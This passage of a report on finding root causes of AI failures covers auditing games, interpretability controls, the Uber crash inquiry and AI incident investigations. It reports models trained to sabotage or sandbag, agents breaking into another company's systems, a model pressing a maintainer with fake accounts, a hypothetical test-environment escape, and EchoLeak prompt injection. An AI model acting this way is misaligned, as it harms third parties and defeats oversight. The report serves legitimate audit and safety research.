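A planted behaviour may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than Llama. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, as the screening required. If the other six rarely showed their planted behaviour, an auditor who found nothing in them might have been partly right.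 The paper's method for exposing hidden behaviour worked on all seven, but leaving out the weak cases probably made this easier. These figures do not apply directly to the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama.

### Telling faulty models from sound ones

In all of these tests, the auditors knew that something was wrong with the model. Auditors who check a model before release first have to decide whether it has a fault, and they can mistakenly report one in a sound model.

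In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing procedure on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does this job in real audits had two hours to study the results. He correctly judged whether each of the five models was a saboteur, which he would have done one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each.

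The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left it out. The sabotage was not clear from the averages either, because even the sound models behaved oddly fairly often. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. For rare misbehaviour, an auditor should therefore look at the worst cases as well as the averages.

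Auditors did much worse when the red team tried to mislead them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which had learned to perform below their ability in tests (sandbagging). After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right. Labelling all five as not sandbagging would have got three right. The red team had given the other models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, and the auditors mistook several of these for signs of sandbagging.

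Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both faulty models. Some sound models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model was faulty. A developer who only wants to restore full performance can use this remedy without knowing which models are faulty.

### Do planted causes resemble natural ones?

Most planted faults have a single cause, which the red team chose, and a strong effect, because otherwise the test would be pointless. They are also recent, since the red team usually adds them by fine-tuning a finished model. Natural faults can lack all three properties. For example, the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update may have arisen only because several changes were combined.

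These differences could make planted faults easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. In the hidden-objective test, the auditors could search for one set of documents that explained everything, but Anthropic warns that a real model may have no such set.

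In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find. A red team can train a model directly to hide what it does, while a model that picked up the same behaviour by accident might discuss it openly in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues make this point about their own models, but add that a natural fault could be harder to find if the model reasons about the audit and adapts to it. Success rates on planted faults are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for natural faults.

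Nobody knows which kind of model with a planted fault is most like a future faulty one, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways and distrusting a tool that works on only one kind. This protects against tools that work only because of a quirk in one training method, but somebody still chose the fault in every model.

Another response is to use the same tools on faults that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents, which had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, also found real oddities in Claude 4. But nobody can count how many it missed, because there is no complete list of Claude 4's oddities to check against.

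Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker.

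This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This makes the explanation likely, because they had predicted an unusual kind of error before finding it. To establish it as the cause, they would have to compare models trained with and without those examples.

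## When does an explanation count as an established cause?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. It made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. Researchers have obtained plausible heatmaps, features and circuits from networks with random weights, which had learned no mechanism for these explanations to describe. An auditor who gets a plausible explanation from a trained network therefore needs some further reason to believe it.

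### The same analysis on a random network

A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input. BERT, a 2018 language model, turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and even with random weights it gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different lists. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can learn which lists tend to come from bad film reviews. In that case the probe has learned to recognise bad reviews, and BERT has only kept the words distinct.

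To measure how much of a probe's success comes from what the network has learned, the researchers compared the trained BERT with random versions of it:

1. They ran the trained BERT on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each sentence into one list of numbers.
2. They trained a probe on these lists to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and measured its accuracy on sentences it had not seen.
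3. They replaced BERT's weights with random numbers and trained a new probe in the same way. They did this 100 times.
4. They counted the random versions whose probes did at least as well as the probe on the trained BERT.

If k of the B random versions do at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine match it, p is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

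The probe on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from the probes on random versions at any layer. Its advantage over them grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference.

In two other experiments, the trained networks did better than the random ones. A probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random versions. In the small language model Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's initial word representations, before any layer had processed them. After a pass through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to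 be chance. So the model does learn something about geography in its layers, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

Beating a random network is a weak test of an explanation. It shows that a result depends on training, but the network may not use the information that the probe found, and other explanations may fit just as well. It also doesn't show which part of the training mattered. To find that out, the paper suggests other comparisons, such as with a partly trained network or one with a single block of layers randomised.

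Sometimes the explanation tool itself should be compared with a partly random version. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders with some parts frozen instead of trained. When a classifier used an autoencoder's five best features to recognise a property of a text, the frozen versions did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. Randomising the language model would not have revealed that the autoencoders could do nearly as well without full training.

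### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, an explanation is a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network, such as "What happens to the output if this attention head is off?" Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(q(network), e(q))

Here e is the explanation, q(network) is what the network does, e(q) is what the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. The researcher chooses which questions to ask and what kinds of explanation to allow, and can test only a sample of the questions. The paper distinguishes four ways this can go wrong.

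Estimation error comes from a limited sample. The salmon result is an example, and the researchers reproduced it in a random BERT by comparing many summaries of its activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences. The correction auditors use for many candidate slices also deals with such chance findings. Circuits, too, depend on the sample of prompts researchers used to find them, yet *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that studies rarely report how stable their circuits are.

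Poor fit means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind is inaccurate. Suppose a network flags a payment as suspicious if exactly one of two details, the address or the card, has changed. An auditor tries to explain it with a weighted sum of the two details plus a constant. If all four combinations count equally, the best such sum gives both details a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 every time. The auditor might conclude that neither detail matters, although together they determine the output. More data would not help. Circuits can also fit poorly. They typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and the error under investigation may be in the unexplained part.

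A researcher can also measure one thing and make a claim about another. In an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons (single units in the network) to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs for this kind of task. The first test correctly measured the effect of removing that signal, but it provides little evidence that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of the capital.

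The remaining problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could, in principle, single out one value for it. When the cause of a failure is not identifiable, more evidence of the same kind will not show which explanation is right.

### Two pathways with the same result

Overdetermination is one source of this problem, and the paper illustrates it with a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by keeping some units and setting the others to zero:

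| Units in the circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Prediction for X = 0 with A forced to 1 | Prediction for X = 0 with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the circuits match the ordinary outputs perfectly. Choosing the simplest of them would rule out the complete circuit, which contains both units, and leave a tie between A and B. The last two columns show that when the researcher forces one unit to 1 while the input is 0, only the complete circuit makes the right prediction every time.

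When X is 1, the output stays at 1 if only unit A or only unit B is removed, but changes to 0 if both are removed. Removing units one at a time would therefore miss both of them. If an established cause must change the failure when it alone changes, neither unit qualifies, but the pair does. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that goes beyond this simple test by holding other factors fixed. With B held at 0, for example, the output depends on A.

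Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends testing in both directions, by switching parts off when they are active and on when they are not. Switching a part on reveals its role when either of two parts is enough to produce the output, while switching it off reveals its role when the output needs both. Mueller also points out that perfect redundancy may be rare in language models, where similar parts usually add to one another's effects. Removing one then lowers the score a little even if the answer stays the same.

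Mueller also warns that the first event in a chain of causes does not always cause the last. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. An auditor could similarly conclude, wrongly, that a hospital tag caused a diagnosis after showing only that the tag activates a unit and that the unit affects the diagnosis. To establish the tag as a cause, the auditor has to change it and check whether the diagnosis changes.

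### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched all the possible sub-networks for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", that were consistent with the units' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms that compute XOR and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's steps under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for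 each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Some of these explanations differ only in wording. In one network, the algorithms include "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not true that both inputs are 1 or neither is". These are the same rule, and they match the same units with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. But the step "at least one input is 1" also matches either of two units, which would matter to an auditor who had to choose one to edit.

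It is unclear how far the result applies to large models. Networks trained on several rules at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may also have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

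Yavuz found a milder version of the problem in real language models. Some questions required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run in which the model only had to name the country. This usually changed the preferred answer from the final one (Paris) to the intermediate one (France), while copying 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three models, the full group had changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. So a claim that particular neurons control the answer may also be true of other sets of neurons.

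### Does a successful fix confirm the diagnosis?

A fix can work even when the diagnosis was wrong, because retraining, new data and new instructions all change more than the suspected fault. OpenAI's goblin fix, for instance, could succeed whether the reward or the data had sustained the habit. Developers still often conclude that a diagnosis was right because the fix worked.

The failure may also go away by itself. Suppose a chatbot answers each of 1,000 questions wrongly in 20% of attempts, at random. A developer collects the 200 or so questions it got wrong in one test, adds an instruction and asks them again. About 160 of the new answers will be right even if the instruction does nothing.

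In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures recur, using 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. When they ran the task again, the same failure returned only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Yet restarting the task solved it in at most 6.9% of cases within three attempts, including when a critic advised the agents. So most of the failures that disappeared were replaced by different ones. A developer who checked only whether the original failure was gone would have mistaken many of these for repairs.

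Other systems recover by luck more often. In *AgentTether* (2026), retrying without any diagnosis resolved 43% of 123 agent failures, compared with 60% when the system diagnosed the failure first. The diagnosis therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), the agents mostly failed at arithmetic. Sending their sums to a calculator, a fix that seemed to follow directly from the diagnosis, did not do significantly better than a plain retry.

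Luck is not the only alternative, because a repair can have a real effect for the wrong reason. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. These models tended to give whatever answer had been common for similar questions in training. Two repair methods, HINT and SCR, trained them to pay more attention to the parts of the picture that people considered relevant. Accuracy rose on a test where the common answers were different. Shrestha and colleagues then repeated the training with the wrong parts of the picture:

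| Parts of the picture used in the repair | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The repairs worked equally well when they directed the models to the wrong parts of the pictures. They seem to have helped by weakening what the models had learned in training, as training accuracy fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. A simple penalty that used no information about the pictures raised test accuracy to 48.9%. The models may well have relied too much on common answers, but the improvement was not evidence that they had started using the right parts of the pictures.

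The same problem affects repairs inside a network. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examines earlier work that linked truthfulness to 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads. With the original editing method, changing those heads made the model more truthful, and changing random heads usually did not. The comparison favoured the chosen heads because the method derived its edits from the same activations it had used to choose them. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits were each as effective as retraining across the whole model. This goes further than Hase and colleagues' finding that patching did not predict where edits to facts would work best.

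### Comparisons that can separate the two

To find out whether a repair worked because the diagnosis was right, a developer needs a placebo as well as a plain rerun. Suppose a company's chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, and a developer suspects that it ignores the dates on documents. The developer tries two instructions on 100 failures (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Failures corrected |
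|---|---|
| None, just a rerun | 30 |
| "Read each document carefully" | 55 |
| "Check the date on each document" | 60 |

The new instruction corrects twice as many failures as a rerun, but most of the gain comes from telling the chatbot to be careful. Only five corrections support the diagnosis, and those could be due to chance. The placebo for retraining is another training run of the same length without the targeted change, and the placebo for added data is an equal amount of data that does not address the suspected fault. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) includes "null edits" among the controls for changes to a system that diagnoses a support chatbot's failures.

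The repair should also help mainly where the suspected fault is present. If the instruction about dates corrects just as many failures when all the documents are current, it must be working in some other way. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) made this comparison for agents whose commands sometimes changed before reaching the program that would run them. The researchers replayed 360 failures with the agents' actions held fixed. Repairing the commands rescued 137 of the 173 runs with an altered command and none of the 187 without one. The altered command was therefore a cause of those 137 failures, since the agents made no new decisions and could not have succeeded through a lucky second attempt. The other 36 runs with an altered command probably had a further fault.

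The most direct test is to put the fault back. The developer takes questions that the chatbot answers correctly and asks each one twice, once with an outdated document added and once with a current document of the same length. If the chatbot gives the wrong hours only when the outdated documents are added, they are an established cause of that error. This test doesn't depend on a repair, so the developer doesn't have to explain why a repair worked.

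A repair that fails does not refute the diagnosis either. If the failure is overdetermined, removing one real cause leaves another in place.

### Useful explanations and true ones

Some researchers think that an explanation only has to be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and now prefers to work on specific problems and measure its progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. On this view, it hardly matters that a network has 45,543 valid explanations if any of them lets a developer predict and correct its errors.

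Explanations that agree on every input so far can disagree on the next one. In the two-unit network, the circuits "A" and "B" both predict every ordinary output correctly. But a developer who relied on circuit A and deleted that unit to stop an unwanted output would see no change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, but argues that a claim that an explanation is useful needs the same controls as a claim that it is true, because a placebo can also be useful.

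Realists hold that a network carries out one particular computation and that better experiments can find it. The two-unit network supports this view, because forcing each unit to 1 singled out the right circuit. Better methods can also make explanations more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under certain changes to the data used to find it, but warns against treating the circuit as a complete account of the model.

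Explanations that seem to disagree may also describe a single mechanism, if circuits with different parts carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work that found this, but the circuits it compared, which came from different reasonable choices of analysis, were not interchangeable. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the remaining candidates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, in which several parallel pathways produced the answer at the same time.

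An auditor can often avoid this dispute by making a narrower claim. The effect of a specified change on a specified output has one true value, which anyone with access to the network can measure. In the example of the 40 misread X-rays, covering the hospital tag corrected four more errors than covering a patch of background did. Pragmatists and realists can both accept that result once there are enough X-rays to rule out chance. To claim that the error comes from a particular unit, the auditor must also show that no other unit would have passed the same test.

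## What do outside investigators need to find the cause of an incident?

Investigators need the version of the system that failed, and a record of what it did, to rerun it with one thing changed. The developer usually holds both after an incident. The investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 shows how much outsiders can establish with good records, and what they can still miss.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019),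 reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

### How the car lost track of a pedestrian

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
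| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the software, because the log alone did not show why it kept treating a walking woman as stationary. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. The software also assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away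 from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

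This traces the wrong predictions to specific design choices, but it does not explain the wrong labels. The NTSB gives two explanations for those. One is the missing crosswalk, but the NTSB also reports that the software could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, so the missing crosswalk explains the predicted path better than the label. The other is the difficulty of identifying objects, which may be true but does not explain why the software failed to recognise this woman when such systems recognise many other pedestrians. A more specific explanation would require experiments on the recognition software, such as replaying the sensor data with the bicycle edited out.

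### Checking a witness and replaying the crash

The operator said she had been paying attention to the tablet showing the driving system's status, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. A camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds to one second before the impact, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

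The investigators could reject her explanation because other people's equipment had recorded the same events. They also compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's modules, and the two agreed. An investigation of a language model needs similar cross-checks because the model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

Two organisations re-created the crash to test whether the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking might have prevented it. Uber's system switched that braking off whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo's product. But Thatcham Research, a British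 testing organisation, ran its test on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Uber then simulated the crash with driving software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But since the crash, Uber had changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer waited a second before braking. The new version also labelled the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough to prevent the crash. To test that, Uber would have had to rerun the old software with only that rule changed.

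### Software, operator or company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not include the classification errors in its statement of probable cause. It expected a system under development to make such errors, and criticised Uber for not guarding against them.

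The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking. So an attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking or the newer software would probably have prevented the death on its own. Each of the three failures was a cause in the sense that the death probably would not have happened without it, but the evidence does not determine which one to call the main cause.

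The choice affects what people fix. Dismissing the operator would have left the next one with the same tedious job, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, though it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. After the crash, it restored the second operator and installed a camera that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

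The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. This probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Uber supplied comprehensive data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

### Which records to keep

AI agents rarely leave such a complete record in outsiders' hands. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they seldom contain an agent's instructions, reasoning or actions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating incidents that sorts possible causes into three kinds:

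- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the surrounding code.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as vague instructions, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

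In this account, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. For example, a customer-service agent might give a buyer generic advice because a limit on database requests kept it from looking up the order. An investigator who saw only the advice might blame the model, but one who also had the log of the failed request could trace the problem to the tool.

Investigators still have to test the hypotheses the framework produces. Calling an error a "failure of understanding" describes the error but doesn't establish its cause. The categories can also overlap. For example, a badly specified reward is part of how developers built the system, but it also defines the agent's task.

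Ezell and colleagues match each kind of factor to the records that could reveal it. They want developers to keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including the model's reasoning and tool responses. Developers should also keep a history of changes to the training data, learning methods and code. Incident reports should give the system's exact version and settings, including the random seed, but could leave out private details if investigators can get the full records on request.

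Public information was not enough to fully explain EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's own request or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but they could not judge how well the fix had dealt with the cause. To find out, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of Microsoft's changes.

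Developers can also delete evidence before an investigation starts. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. An investigator who learned of an incident after six weeks might find no transcript. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money, even if nobody has reported a problem.

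Logs are less reliable if the agent under investigation can alter them. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as carefully as other critical security systems.

### From records to experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 28 July, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR would ideally have independent researchers lead these investigations,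 or at least review them thoroughly.

METR's questions about the scope of an incident include which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. Investigators would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people or would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether copies of a model colluded. Questions about the origin of the behaviour include whether particular training runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause.

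Answering these questions takes several kinds of access:

| Access METR asks for | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | The order of events and the situations to recreate |
| Running every model involved | How often the behaviour returns, and which changes to the situation stop it |
| Interviews with staff | Undocumented decisions and leads to follow |
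| Searching the training data with a language model | How often similar behaviour occurred in training |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed | Whether those parts caused the behaviour |

Suppose an agent escapes its test environment to find the answers to a test. Investigators recreate the situation 100 times, and the agent escapes in 20 of the runs. They then search the training records and find one set of tasks in which 5% of rewarded attempts involved a similar escape, compared with 0.1% in the other tasks.

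This makes the set suspicious, but the agent may have already learned to escape and only had more opportunities to do so in those tasks. To find out, the investigators need to train one copy without the suspicious set and another without a random set of the same size. If the first copy escapes in 4 of 100 runs and the second in 21, the suspicious set is probably a cause. They would want to repeat the comparison with several copies of each kind.

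The Decoder reports that METR considers this kind of retraining helpful for "even more thorough" investigations. It is likely to be the first item a company refuses because of cost. Without it, investigators can still establish which features of the situation trigger the behaviour, but they can usually only hypothesise about how the behaviour arose in training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner.

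Running the model also helps investigators determine what kind of failure occurred. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. For example, an agent that deletes a company's files may have misread an instruction as permission. Investigators could test this by clarifying the instruction and checking whether the agent still deletes the files.

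### Why access to outputs is not enough

Casper and colleagues' objection to audits based only on outputs is even stronger after an incident. If the NTSB could only have driven the Uber car past dummies, it might have found that the car sometimes failed to stop, but it would have had little chance of discovering that the software discarded an object's earlier positions. Investigators with access to the code and logs could find that rule, and if they could also change it, they could test its effect.

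The timing of outsiders' access also matters. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and they can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but its argument about timing applies whoever does the work.

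The first outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much smaller than METR's proposal. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to beSpacific's repost of the account (2026), they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. That period covers what the agents did, but not the training that may have taught them to do it. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted no information important to their conclusions. Readers can see where the investigators thought redactions mattered, but cannot check the redacted material.

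In another case, the organisation running the tests and the model's developer both investigated. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) published an incident report and improved its security, then, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why the model had behaved this way. Anthropic carried out its own analysis. Comparing two separate analyses can reveal mistakes in either, but AISI had built the test environment and Anthropic had built the model, so each was partly investigating its own work.

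### Secrecy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Logs can contain customers' private messages, and model weights and training methods are valuable to competitors and thieves. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent a company from sharing its records. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about legal liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully.

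Attackers also target outside investigators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could reasonably ask whether the attackers would have reached an unreleased model if METR had held a copy.

Investigators can examine a model without taking a copy away. Drawing on Casper and colleagues, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could work on the company's premises or use a special connection that lets them examine the model's internals without letting them download its weights. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft, but the company still controls the building or the connection, so investigators may need a way to verify that it has supplied the right version of the model and complete logs. They may have no second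 source to check against, unlike the NTSB, which could compare Uber's data with Volvo's.

Secrecy also limits what others can learn from an incident. A regulator's staff may lack the expertise to analyse the evidence, and if only they see all of it, nobody outside can check their conclusions. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies.

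### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how they can comply. Its third draft, from 2025, committed signatories to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and to provide a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out at the time that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. A company could therefore give a plausible explanation without testing it, even when an experiment was possible.

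The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 73, as adopted in 2024, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The Article does not require the provider to establish why the system failed, or to let independent researchers investigate. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

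Article 73 of the EU AI Act protects some of the evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After an incident, developers often want to change the prompt, retrain the model or restore an older version right away. If they do so without saving the version that failed, nobody can rerun the failure.
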